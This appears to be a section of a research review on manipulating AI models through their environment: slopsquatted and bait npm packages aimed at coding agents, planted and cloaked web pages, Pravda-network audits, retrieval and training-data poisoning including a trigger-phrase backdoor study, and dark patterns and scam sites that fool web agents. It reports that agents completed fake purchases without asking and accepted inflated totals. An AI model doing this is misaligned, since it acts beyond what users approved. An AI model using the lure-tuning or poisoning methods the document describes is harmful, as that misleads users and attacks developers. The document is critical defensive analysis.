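The day after publication, Misal and Raj added that the packages were allegedly the work of a known security researcher. They still considered the packages malware because the code collected far more data than a researcher would need to prove an installation, and nothing in the packages mentioned research. The packages' author soon replaced the data-collecting code on at least one server with a harmless script, then told Misal and Raj that there had been no malicious intent. The author said the data was meant to show companies that they were vulnerable and to support reports to them, possibly for bug bounties. Misal and Raj softened their wording and noted that no actual secrets or credentials appeared to have been taken.

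That conflicts with Koi Security's claim that the packages were stealing tokens. Changes between the waves can't explain the disagreement, because Misal and Raj compared samples from all four and found 257 of the 259 lines of code identical. Their analysis is more detailed, but the dispute remains unresolved.

Paul McCarty of OpenSourceMalware, which keeps a database of malicious packages, said in June 2026 that the publisher was a bug-bounty researcher he had tracked since at least 2024. This researcher mainly worked on dependency confusion, did some typosquatting, and sometimes crossed ethical lines. McCarty also estimated that bug-bounty researchers published 25 to 41 percent of the malicious packages added to the OSV database between October 2024 and January 2025. Counts of malicious packages can therefore greatly overstate the number that criminals published.

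### The package unused-imports

The public malware record for this package, OSV's *Malicious code in unused-imports (npm)* (2025), dates from October 27, 2025. According to the record, the package contains code that steals access tokens, and any computer on which it was installed should be treated as fully compromised. npm has since put the name under a security hold and replaced the package with a placeholder.

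In *What is Slopsquatting?*, Durnas reports that unused-imports still had 233 downloads a week in early February 2026, more than three months after it was recorded as malware. Durnas suggests that models may still recommend the name, other software may require it, or outdated instructions may mention it. Durnas believes that slopsquatting is already happening but concedes that nobody can prove what attackers intended when they chose their names. The article also shows Claude offering to install unused-imports, but the exchange is imagined.

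The name also has an obvious source other than a model. The npm page for the real plugin, *eslint-plugin-unused-imports*, instructs users to call it "unused-imports" in their configuration files. A developer who saw that line in a project could easily type the short name after "npm install". The page shows about 4.2 million downloads a week, so one such mistake for every 18,000 downloads would be enough to explain all 233.

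A model trained on many configuration files could make the same mistake, much as models confuse Python modules with packages. Researchers could test this by asking current models how to find unused imports and counting how often they give the short name. Neither Koi Security nor Durnas reports running such a test.

McCarty offers another candidate, a malicious npm package called Events Channel, which had 168,000 downloads by June 2026. McCarty had reported it to Microsoft, which owns npm, a week and a half earlier, but it was still available. McCarty calls it both a typosquat and a name a model invented. It differs by one letter from a 13-year-old package that, according to McCarty, nobody uses, so mistyping that package's name is unlikely to explain so many downloads. McCarty has seen it in home-made MCP servers, programs that connect agents to outside tools and data. People often write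 these with a model's help, so a model may well have supplied the name. But McCarty doesn't describe testing any model and doesn't know how the name got into that code.

### The August 2026 flood

In August 2026, someone published more than 700 malicious packages on npm within 48 hours. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* counts 788 packages and calls the malware WEL1DROPPER. A developer who used one of the packages on Windows, macOS or Linux risked giving the attacker control of the computer and access to its data.

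The headline calls the campaign slopsquatting, but the article says only that the names "appear" to be slopsquatted or "randomly generated typo-squatting" names. Slopsquatting and typosquatting are different methods, and a randomly generated name may be neither. OpenSourceMalware gives no evidence that a model produced any of the names.

Sonatype and Socket use a different label, "Flooding Dropper". Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* explains that many package names combined a few recurring terms, such as "bnpl" ("buy now, pay later"), with other words. The attacker seems to have created publisher accounts automatically and released only a few packages from each. Sonatype counts 846 components, while Socket's *Flooding Dropper* lists 789 distinct packages and 865 "artifacts". Sonatype may have counted different versions of a package separately.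 Neither company attributes the names to AI models.

Generating names by formula is a poor way to slopsquat, because random combinations of words will rarely match a model's answer exactly.

Churilov's registry check is a rough test of whether the flood of 788 packages used names that models commonly invent. The check covered about six months to November 7, 2026, including the flood, and only one of the invented names gained a malware record after the models produced it. An attacker using commonly invented names would probably have claimed many more of those on Churilov's list. The test would miss names that models invent only when asked specialised questions, such as how to connect to a particular payment service.

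Dependency confusion may be a better explanation here too. OpenSourceMalware suspects that the flood grew out of Moika, a campaign from earlier in 2026, because both focused on Russian financial companies and shared some techniques. SafeDep (2026) found Moika packages that impersonated a payment tool from Sberbank, a Russian bank. Microsoft's *33 malicious npm packages abuse dependency confusion profile developer environments* (2026) describes packages that copied internal names under nine organisations' scopes. SafeDep links one of the accounts involved to Moika.

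If the people behind Moika also published these packages, they may have been guessing at names that payment companies use internally, and publishing hundreds would have improved their odds. But that link is unconfirmed, and neither OpenSourceMalware nor Sonatype matches the 788 names to any company's code. They also report no victims or download figures, so they provide no evidence that an AI model was involved in installing any of the packages.

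### Bait packages written for coding agents

*Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) describes a campaign that doesn't need invented names. ReversingLabs, the security company where Pezo works, calls the campaign PromptMink and attributes it to Famous Chollima, a North Korean group. The attackers published 60 packages in more than 300 versions over seven months, mostly for developers who work with cryptocurrency. Some of the packages are bait. They work roughly as advertised and contain no harmful code, but installing one also installs a second package that steals passwords and wallet files. Later versions gave the attackers remote access to the computer and copied whole projects. When npm removed a harmful package, the attackers replaced it, and the bait packages kept their reputation.

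Pezo suspects that the attackers meant the bait for coding agents, because they produced so many packages and used the descriptions to boast about how well the packages work. A January 2026 post on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, supports this. In it, a bot named Zora wrote that it had used one of the bait packages to launch a cryptocurrency because the package had a function it needed. But CSO Online's *Supply-chain attacks take aim at your AI coding agents* (2026) notes that the attackers may have controlled the bot.

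The evidence is better for the second case, a cryptocurrency-trading agent that a developer apparently built for a programming competition. The project's history shows that a change co-authored by Claude Opus added the same bait package on February 28, 2026. Pezo reports that the trading agent then ran the malicious code, which gave the attackers access to the user's wallets.

This is the strongest evidence in any of these campaigns that a model helped bring in malware. The co-author listing shows that Claude took part in the change, but not that it chose the package, since the developer may have asked for it by name. Pezo also says the attackers' packages have fooled agents more successfully than people, but gives no count of human victims to compare with the two cases.

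An agent that falls for bait makes a different error from one that invents a name. It correctly names a real package but overrates it because of what the publisher has written about it. In the exposure formula, *h* is 1 because the attacker holds the name from the start, and the attacker works to raise *p*, the chance that a model picks the package. Unlike a slopsquatter, who is limited to names that models invent, a bait package's publisher can choose any free name and keep rewriting the description until models recommend the package. Pezo points out that attackers can test such a lure on a model before releasing it.

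A package description written to bait agents counts as environment shaping, like other slanted wording, unless it contains an instruction to install the package. CSO Online quotes a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the United States and its Five Eyes intelligence partners that agents more often choose tools with "persuasive descriptions". The warning is about tools that agents call, but the same weakness probably affects which packages they choose.

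Neither making models less likely to invent names nor checking that a package exists would stop bait. A developer who looked for a recent publication date or missing documentation might catch a new slopsquat but would find neither in a bait package that has worked well for months. The attack doesn't depend entirely on a weakness specific to agents. Even a careful developer could fall for it, because reading all of the package's own code would reveal nothing harmful.

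### North Korean attacks on genuine packages

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing company, published *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* on July 29, 2026, and corrected a detail in August. The report links the compromise of four existing npm packages to one North Korean group, with medium confidence. For three of them, debug, chalk and axios, the attackers deceived a trusted maintainer and then released a malicious update under the package's real name. If a model had correctly recommended axios while the malicious update was available, the user could still have installed malware.

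AWS discusses slopsquatting in a separate passage on AI, where it calls the technique "emerging" and gives no example. AWS does not say anywhere in the article that North Korean attackers have used it. The group AWS describes has several names, but Famous Chollima, which Pezo says is behind PromptMink, is not one of them.

These attacks reached far more people than any known case of slopsquatting. Axios has more than 100 million downloads a week, and AWS cites a Wiz Research estimate that the debug and chalk compromises affected about one in ten cloud environments within two hours. Attackers who can take over packages like these have little reason to wait for a model to invent a name. Slopsquatting takes much less skill and doesn't require deceiving a maintainer, so it may appeal more to attackers with fewer resources.

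| Case | Was there malware? | Did the name come from a model? | Did a model cause an installation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhantomRaven | Yes, judging by its effects, but the author says it was research | Not shown; dependency confusion fits better | Claimed without direct evidence |
| unused-imports, part of PhantomRaven | Yes, until npm replaced it | Not shown; the real plugin's instructions use the same name | Possible but not shown |
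| Events Channel | Yes | Claimed, but without a published test | Possible but not shown |
| August 2026 flood | Yes | No evidence; the attacker seems to have used a formula | No evidence |
| PromptMink | Yes | No evidence; the bait relies on its description | Probably in one project, though the developer may have chosen the package |
| North Korean attacks described by AWS | Yes | No; the packages were genuine | None reported |

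## Planted web pages that models repeat as fact

PromptMink's bait worked because coding agents tended to accept a publisher's description of its own package. Chatbots that search the web can make the same mistake with ordinary pages. When a user asks about something recent or obscure, the software around the model runs a search, copies text from a handful of results into the model's input and has the model write an answer from it. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The model may point out disagreements between pages, but if only one page covers the subject, the model often repeats it as fact, so the page's author effectively controls the answer.

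### Data voids

Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined the term "data void" in May 2018 for search queries that turn up few results or none. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) also applied the term to queries whose only results are deeply problematic, and described how people with political or commercial aims exploit such gaps in search engines. A person who sees one odd website in a list of search results has some warning that little has been written on the subject. A chatbot may turn the same website into a confidently worded paragraph, and the reader can easily miss that it has only one source.

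An attacker can exploit a data void much as a slopsquatter exploits an unregistered package name, because a model will predictably use whatever appears there. But only one publisher can hold a package name, and anyone can publish another page on the same subject as the attacker's. The void may therefore close as soon as other people write about that subject.

Small languages are likely to have more voids. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) examines an AI service in Iceland during a contested referendum and reports that trustworthy Icelandic material was scarce or absent for many of the questions. An invented event starts out as a void in every language, because reliable outlets don't report on something that never happened.

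Planted text can also reach a model through its training data. A search can return a page within hours of publication, and the model usually stops repeating the false claim once the page disappears or better ones outrank it. Planted text takes much longer to reach a model through training, and the model keeps what it has learned until the developer retrains or replaces it. Asking the question again with search switched off can help show whether a false claim came from search or training.

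### An invented hot-dog championship

In early February 2026, the BBC technology columnist Thomas Germain published a ranking of the best tech journalists at eating hot dogs on a personal website. The ranking put Germain first and cited a South Dakota championship that doesn't exist. Germain writes in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* that the job took 20 minutes. Within about a day, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results) were repeating the claim. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it as fact. Some answers suggested that the page might be a joke, so Germain added a statement that it was not satire, and the chatbots then seemed to take it more seriously. A second invented list, on another subject, also worked.

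The title of Schneier's (2026) discussion of the test, *Poisoning AI Training Data*, is misleading. The chatbots repeated the planted page within a day, which is far too short a time for a company to train and release a new model, so the chatbots must have found the page by searching.

Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* reports that Google's figures show almost no searches for the topic, which made the topic easy to dominate. *N* in the exposure formula was therefore close to zero. The test shows how easily one person can fill a gap in published information, but it can't show how many people planted pages mislead.

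This void also closed quickly. On February 25, a reader of Schneier's blog reported that Grok, xAI's chatbot, now described the page as a deliberate fake. By then, news coverage of the test was probably the main material on the subject. Google had also changed its spam policies by June 2026 to explicitly cover attempts to manipulate AI answers, according to McKaye (2026) in *Retrieval poisoning isn't a spam problem*. McKaye considers the rule almost unenforceable.

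### False phone numbers and pages that only crawlers see

Criminals have used the same weakness to plant false customer-service numbers. In August 2025, The Washington Post described a man who searched for the phone number of the cruise line Royal Caribbean, called the one in Google's AI Overview and gave his card details to an impostor. In December 2025, the security company Aurascape described a campaign that spread false airline numbers across hacked government and university websites, as well as YouTube and Yelp. Perplexity, an AI search engine, and Google's AI Overviews presented some of these numbers as official.

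Phone numbers suit this kind of fraud because the digits don't show a model who will answer. Airlines and cruise lines publish genuine numbers, so the correct information isn't entirely missing. But many companies make their numbers hard to find, so the impostors' pages may match the question most closely. These cases show that the method works outside demonstrations. Nobody has published a count of the victims, and ordinary search results contained false support numbers long before AI summaries existed.

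A website can also show AI systems a different page from the one people see, because many of the programs that fetch pages for AI companies identify themselves. Search-engine spammers have long used the same technique, called "cloaking". In October 2025, the security company SPLX tested it with a website for a fictional designer. Human visitors saw an ordinary portfolio, while AI tools received a damning account of the designer's work and repeated it. In a second test with invented job applicants, an AI tool ranked one candidate first after reading an inflated CV shown only to AI systems, but last when it read the CV shown to people.

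Franklin and colleagues treat cloaking mainly as a way to deliver hidden commands, but SPLX's pages worked without them. Cloaking also makes a false answer harder to investigate, because a user who follows the link to check it will find a harmless page.

### Two audits of the Pravda network

The most closely studied case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators in dozens of languages. The French agency Viginum exposed the network in February 2024 and traced it to an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, estimated that the network publishes at least 3.6 million articles a year. Few people read the sites, and one in English averaged 955 visitors a month. The nonprofit therefore suspected that the network was meant for AI models, and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

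Low readership is only indirect evidence of that aim, since propagandists may also publish in bulk to impress the people who pay them. Whatever the aim, the material has spread beyond the network's own sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) describes links to those sites in Wikipedia articles, which chatbots often use as a source.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published the first large audit in March 2025. *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) covers ten chatbots and 15 false claims that the network had spread. NewsGuard put each claim to each chatbot in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request designed to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55 percent repeated the false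 claim, 48.22 percent debunked it and 18.22 percent did neither.

Seven weeks later, on April 22, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok for *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), using four instances of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5 percent) supported a false claim, and 14 of those came from Gemini.

The difference in questions probably explains much of the gap between 34 and 5 percent. A third of NewsGuard's were deliberately hostile, and NewsGuard did not publish separate results for each style. The 150 hostile requests could account for many of the 151 false answers, but other questions also produced some. Six of the ten chatbots accepted the false premise of "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" (The social network was never available in Ukraine.) Alyukov and colleagues took five questions from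 NewsGuard's report, but their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, lists this one as "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", which removes the false premise and makes the question easier to answer correctly.

NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends the three prompt styles as covering the full range of real users, including hostile ones. That is reasonable for testing safeguards, but the neutral and leading questions matter most for environment-shaping attacks, because a propagandist who asks a chatbot for propaganda has not been deceived by a planted page.

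The two tests also scored answers differently. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a caveat urging caution, whereas Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. The delay may also have helped the chatbots in the second test, because NewsGuard's report had explained why several of the claims were false, and by April a search could find those corrections.

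The two audits agree more closely on how often chatbots cited the network. NewsGuard found links to its false stories in 56 of 450 answers, or 12 percent. Alyukov and colleagues found links to its sites in 34 of 416, or 8 percent. All 34 were among the 320 answers to the ten questions about narrow claims, a rate of 11 percent, and none were answers to the three questions about widely debunked claims. Only four of the 34 used the network's pages to support a false claim, but about a third of the others presented them as one side of "conflicting reports".

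Alyukov and colleagues conclude that data voids explain these citations better than grooming does. They use "grooming" mainly to mean planting text for models to learn in training, and neither audit offers good evidence of that. Some of the articles the chatbots cited in NewsGuard's audit dated from February 2025, so the chatbots must have found them by searching. NewsGuard's McKenzie Sadeghi also observed, in Lawfare in June 2025, that chatbots do well on widely covered events and fail in data voids.

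Voids and deliberate manipulation are compatible, however, because a manipulator needs a void to fill. Alyukov and colleagues argue that a network trying to exploit voids would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas this one copies everything. But anyone who publishes millions of translated articles will fill many voids without choosing them. A false answer misleads a user equally whether or not somebody planned it, although the publisher's intentions affect how the network will behave next. Alyukov and colleagues also warn that their study is preliminary. Asking the same 13 questions 32 times each measures the chatbots' consistency, but it doesn't show how they would handle other claims.

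### Audits from 2026

Failure rates in later audits range from about 17 to 70 percent, mostly because the audits used different questions. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports on a test by the UK think tank Demos, which put 50 claims to five models in English, German and French. The claims came from articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human-rights organisation founded in 2021 by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of Russia's Wagner mercenary group. In 16.6 percent of the answers, the model endorsed the claims or treated the organisation's reporting as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9 percent discussed the topic without mentioning that the source was under sanctions, and 52 percent rejected the claims in some way.

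Miller (2026), who led the research, gives the total as 3,000 answers in *AI Manipulation* and calls the models "frontier" models. At least two of them, GPT-4.1 Mini and Mistral Small 3.2, are small, cheap models. OpenAI told Nilsson-Julien that it had retired GPT-4.1 Mini and had offered it only to developers, not in ChatGPT.

Miller also argues that the organisation deliberately prepared its pages for AI systems. The answers linked to 437 addresses, many on sites that repeat one another, so a single source looked like many. An audit found that 98 percent of the organisation's pages let AI crawlers extract unlimited text. But a site that sets no limit may be using its software's default, and Miller gives no comparable figure for ordinary news sites. flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG* raises a similar objection. It accepts that chatbots went along with the organisation's claims about one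 time in six, but not that Demos had shown deliberate rigging.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reported more encouraging results. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots on 15 recent false claims from Russia, China and Iran, phrasing each claim as both a neutral and a leading question. The chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time, even though NPR counted any muddled answer as a failure. That looks like a clear improvement on NewsGuard's 48 percent from 2025, but part of the gain may be because the 2026 test left out the hostile requests.

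NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines, a comparison most audits leave out. It counted a search as a failure if every relevant link on the first page repeated the false claim. Chatbots failed less often than search engines, but the AI summaries above search results failed more often. Bing's summaries usually failed to debunk the claims, while Google's debunked most of them. People who switch from a search engine to a chatbot may therefore be less exposed to planted pages, and those who read only the summary may be more exposed. Google objected that the questions were rare and unlike normal use.

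The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) tested models only on topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that, in 128 answers each about false or contested claims, Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the claim 70 percent of the time and Mistral Large 71 percent. Many of these answers were cautious. For example, when asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it had found no independent confirmation. Claude presented the claim as true in 28 percent of the answers that repeated it (about 20 percent of all its answers), and Mistral in 48 percent (about 34 percent of all its answers).

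| Audit | Questions | What counted against the model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 claims, each asked in three ways, one of them hostile | Repeating the claim, even with a caveat | 34% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 neutral or narrow questions | Confirming the claim | 5% |
| Demos, July 2026, as reported by Nilsson-Julien | 50 claims from one sanctioned organisation | Endorsing the claim or treating its source as legitimate | 16.6% |
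| NPR, July 2026 | 15 claims, neutral and leading questions | Anything short of a full debunking | About 25% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | Presenting the claim as true | About 20% (Claude) and 34% (Mistral) |

GDI's results support the idea that models do worst where reliable coverage is scarce. So does a working paper cited by NPR, in which Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are common and reliable ones are few. A model's average failure rate on propaganda therefore depends heavily on how many of the test questions are about topics with little reliable coverage.

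GDI also tested whether known propaganda sites were responsible. Claude's searches returned pages from 191 listed sites for 30 of 34 answers without a block list, but for only one answer with it. Yet the number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly changed (10 in one condition and 13 in the other). The test is small, but it suggests that the claims also reach the model through unlisted sites.

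Two other recent tests are less directly relevant. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* describes an Estonian benchmark of 60 models, in which Claude models came top and Mistral's newest ones finished in the bottom third. A Claude model did the scoring, which could favour other Claude models, although disinformation experts validated it. The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) reports that most chatbots give users content from outlets the EU has sanctioned, but this doesn't show whether the chatbots treat that content as true.

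### How a few added words change a recommendation

Audits can't show what would have happened if a page had been different. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, tested this by changing the text that agents received from the web without changing the pages themselves. A deep-research agent runs many searches to answer a question and writes a long report with citations, which might make it harder to mislead than a chatbot that reads a few pages.

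The team gave 176 questions on 11 topics to three open research agents. Pages that the public can write on, such as Reddit threads and Wikipedia articles, made up 17 to 23 percent of the addresses the agents retrieved. The agents repeatedly retrieved the same few pages for different questions on the same topic. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a product comparison. An attacker therefore doesn't need to guess the user's wording, and can estimate how much influence a comment on a page could have from the share of related questions that lead to that page.

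The researchers then added a short recommendation for something they had invented, such as a restaurant in Austin, Texas. The chance that it ended up in the agent's report is

P(mentioned) = P(returned) × P(mentioned, given that it was returned)

since the agents never mentioned the invented item without having received the altered text. Adding as few as 13 words to one search result was enough for the agents to receive them in 57 to 76 percent of runs. The paper's introduction says that 38 to 51 percent of the reports then mentioned the item, given that the agent had received the text. If so, the overall rate lies between about 22 and 39 percent. The abstract instead gives 38 to 51 percent as the share of all reports that cited the altered text. On either reading, a sentence that anyone could post as a comment had a large effect.

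When the agents received whole Reddit threads, 30 to 53 percent of the reports mentioned the invented item, even though the added text made up no more than 4 percent of what the agents read. In a separate test with 460 questions about risky dietary supplements, altering one page led agents to recommend a made-up compound 10 percent of the time. The rate may have been lower because of the subject, though the tests differed in other ways.

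Zhang and colleagues could not run the attack on commercial products without planting text on the real web. They found that 12.1 percent of the citations in reports from Gemini Deep Research pointed to pages the public can write on, so the opportunity for the attack exists there too. After an early version of the paper appeared, several online communities reported that people were posting material to manipulate AI answers, and a forum about medical supplements changed its moderation.

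Other experiments have varied the wording of a page. Aggarwal and colleagues, whose work Zhang and colleagues summarise, found that an authoritative tone, quotations, citations and statistics affect whether a source appears in an AI answer. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), Alexander Wan and colleagues found that models given conflicting pages mostly gave the answer supported by the page that matched the question most closely, while scientific references and a neutral tone had little effect. The results are compatible because the first study measured how prominently an answer used a page, and the second measured which page's answer the model gave. Both suggest that a page's author can influence the outcome without offering better evidence.

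Marketing firms already sell such rewriting as "generative engine optimisation", and Miller counts more than 50 companies in the business. Most of their work is probably ordinary advertising, but the same techniques work just as well for a fraudulent restaurant as for an honest one.

### Planted text in training data

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023), by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, is the best-known argument that attackers can plant material in a model's training data. Organisations that compile large image collections often distribute only a list of web addresses, and each developer downloads the images separately. Some of the domains on those lists had expired, so a stranger could buy them and supply different images. Carlini and colleagues calculated that an attacker could have bought control of 0.01 percent of either of two popular collections for $60 in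 2022. They also showed that a vandal could time a Wikipedia edit to enter the periodic copy used for training, even if editors removed it from the live site minutes later.

After the researchers warned them, the maintainers of several collections began to publish checksums, digital fingerprints that show whether a file has changed since it was listed. The $60 figure therefore describes the situation before that change. Checksums also reject harmless changes, such as a resized picture, and they don't help a developer who collects fresh text, because there is no earlier version to compare. Attackers can still use expired domains, because a model that searches the web may visit one.

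People often cite an October 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute as proof that a few hundred web pages can corrupt any model. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included documents written to make them produce gibberish whenever a particular rare phrase appeared. About 250 of these documents were enough at every size, although the largest model learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

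The 250 documents implanted that error, since the models had no earlier tendency to respond to the phrase. To trigger it, an attacker would have to get the phrase in front of the model later. Ordinary text doesn't contain the phrase, so nothing else in the training data contradicted the documents. True statements in the training data usually do contradict a false claim about a war or a medicine, so it could take many more documents to make a model repeat such a claim as fact, though the study didn't measure this.

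Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, come closer to showing how training on published falsehoods and slanted reporting affects a model. They first found text coordinated by state media in open collections of training data, then ran training experiments with such text and audited commercial models. According to NPR, models gave more favourable answers about China's government and leaders when asked in Chinese than in English, and the pattern extended to other countries with little media freedom. These governments control the press mainly to influence their own citizens, so the effect on models may be a by-product. A network that publishes only for models would have to produce the same effect without controlling the rest of the news.

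Some developers have begun to remove such material from training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model for European languages. Its developers excluded domains under EU sanctions and the Pravda network from the training text, and they knew of no earlier model built that way. Wack and other researchers found that including fact-checking articles in the training data may greatly improve a model's answers about the claims those articles cover. Neither measure controls what a model finds when it searches the web.

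## Decoys placed where a model will act

Decoys lead a model to do something wrong, such as paying an inflated bill or building a losing position in a board game, whereas planted web pages lead it to state something false. The attacker arranges a page, a document or a street so that the obvious next step is wrong.

### Page designs that mislead people and agents

Most of the evidence concerns web agents, which carry out a user's request by clicking and typing in a browser. They encounter the same "dark patterns" as people, which are page designs that push visitors into doing things they didn't intend. One example is an express delivery box that the shop has already ticked. The ticked box contains no instruction, but a pop-up containing an instruction to click on it is close to prompt injection. Most tests include both kinds of design.

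*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested six agents on 700 tasks on web pages with dark patterns. The team generated 600 of the pages with AI and saved the other 100 from live websites. The agents took the unwanted action in 59.6 to 78.5 percent of attempts on the generated pages and 55 to 71.4 percent on the real ones. On versions of the generated pages without the patterns, the agents completed almost every task and never took the unwanted action, so the patterns caused the failures. Two hundred people who weren't told about the patterns took the unwanted action 31 percent of the time on the generated pages and 33.4 percent on the real ones.

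Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2025), in *SusBench*, found that AI agents and people fell for dark patterns at similar rates. They inserted the patterns into 55 live websites as the pages loaded, and wrote 313 tasks that exposed users to them. Five agents fell for 31.7 to 37.6 percent of the patterns, and 29 people fell for 32.5 percent. Most of the people believed the patterns came from the websites themselves. The participants were young, well educated and used to shopping online, so other groups might do worse.

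Both teams tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, so better models can't explain the disagreement. GPT-5 fell for 70.8 percent of the generated patterns in the first test and 31.7 percent of the patterns in the second. The results for similar types of pattern are more informative, and the table shows how often agents and people fell for each type, using the generated pages from the first test.

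| Type of pattern | Agents, Cuvin and colleagues | People, Cuvin and colleagues | Agents, Guo and colleagues | People, Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extras or options selected in advance | 50–86% | 55% | 63–87% | 56% |
| Confusing wording (the first test also includes misleading layout) | 47–66% | 23% | 48–66% | 53% |
| An optional step that looks compulsory | 46–72% | 34% | 8–17% | 8% |
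| False signs of popularity | 60–94% | 18% | 6–7% | 9% |

Both teams found that agents and people often miss what a shop has selected for them. Their results differ most on false claims of popularity. In an example from Guo and colleagues, the claim promotes a free trial that the user hasn't asked for, so the agent can decline it. Some of Cuvin and colleagues' tasks leave a choice to the agent, such as buying the best air fryer. A claim that one product is popular then looks like evidence, much as a bait package's description does to a coding agent. This difference in tasks probably explains part of the difference in results, although neither team tested that.

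The generated pages may also have been unusually hard for agents, because Cuvin and colleagues had an agent attempt each task and then used the result to make the pattern more effective. They did this only once, and they did not tune the 100 real pages, where agents still did much worse than people.

### Do more capable models fall for more tricks?

Cuvin and colleagues report that the rate of unwanted actions rose from 38.5 percent in the 3-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 VL to 73.7 percent in the 72-billion-parameter version. Letting Gemini 2.5 Flash reason longer raised its rate from 37.6 to 71.2 percent, but OpenAI's o3 showed no such increase.

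In one task, a pop-up urged visitors to buy a particular air fryer before it sold out. When allowed little reasoning, Gemini closed the pop-up as marketing and bought a different air fryer. When allowed more, it also closed the pop-up, but later referred back to it as a possible sign of quality and bought the advertised air fryer.

A simpler explanation for much of the increase is that an agent can't fall for a trick at the checkout if it gets lost before then. The smallest Qwen model completed only 11.7 percent of its tasks, so at least 49.8 percent of its attempts ended with neither a completed task nor an unwanted action. The same was true of at least 46 percent of attempts by Gemini with the least reasoning. A fairer comparison would include only the attempts that reached the dark pattern, as Guo and colleagues' results do.

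How an agent reads a page also affects which tricks work. Two of the agents that Guo and colleagues tested saw only a screenshot, while the other three also received elements of the page's code. The screenshot-only agents fell for about a third of the pop-up advertisements, compared with at most 7 percent for the others, because some close buttons were faint in the image but easy to find in the code. The screenshot-only agents did better with advertisements disguised as ordinary buttons, failing 16 percent of the time, compared with 31 to 55 percent for the others. In some of the others' failures, the software that read the code had picked out the button but not the small word "Advertisement" above it. The differences between individual agents were not statistically significant because the samples were too small, but the recorded sessions support both explanations.

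### Bills that don't add up

*Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (Shi, Fang and Chen, 2026) tested tricks that are harder to notice. Its software altered an imitation online shop while an agent was using it. In one scenario, the software raised the checkout total by 20 percent. In another, it added an item the agent hadn't chosen, such as a donation, to the cart.

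All five agents, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had received a one-line warning that the websites might not be trustworthy. Every agent that reached the checkout still accepted the inflated total and the added item.

Shi and colleagues then gave the agents detailed rules telling them to check the cart for extras and make sure the total matched the items, shipping and tax. With these rules, the agents accepted added items in only 11 to 27 percent of the runs that got that far, but they still accepted the inflated total in 75 to 100 percent. GPT-5.1 accepted the inflated total every time, although it ignored almost every pop-up and sometimes removed added items from the cart without being told to. It objected more often when the total was one and a half or two times the correct amount, so a dishonest shop would do better with a small overcharge.

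Some of these percentages come from very few runs. For example, Qwen3-VL-Plus completed only about eight of its 45 purchases with the inflated total and the one-line warning. Shi and colleagues didn't test people, who may also overlook a small overcharge.

### Fake shops and other scams

In dark-pattern tests, the shop is usually real and the trick makes the user lose some money or privacy, but in a scam the whole website can be fake. *Scamlexity*, by the security company Guardio, describes a 2025 test of Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in agent. Guardio used an AI website builder to make a fake Walmart shop, opened it in Comet and asked the agent to buy an Apple Watch. In some runs, Comet filled in the user's saved address and card details and completed the purchase without asking. In others, it refused or asked the user to finish the checkout.

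Guardio also posed as a manager at the bank Wells Fargo in an email that linked to a real phishing page. Comet opened the link and helped the user fill in the login form. A third test used hidden instructions, so it was prompt injection. Guardio sells protection against scams. It doesn't report how many runs failed, so its tests show that these attacks can work but not how often.

In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the failure rate on a much larger set of sites. They rebuilt 363 reported scam websites in 26 languages as working copies that took no real money. They also built 53 legitimate sites so that an agent couldn't score well by refusing everything. An agent counted as deceived if it took the final step, such as paying or submitting a password.

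| Model | Deceived on scam sites | Completed the task on legitimate sites |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11% | 94% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18% | 100% |
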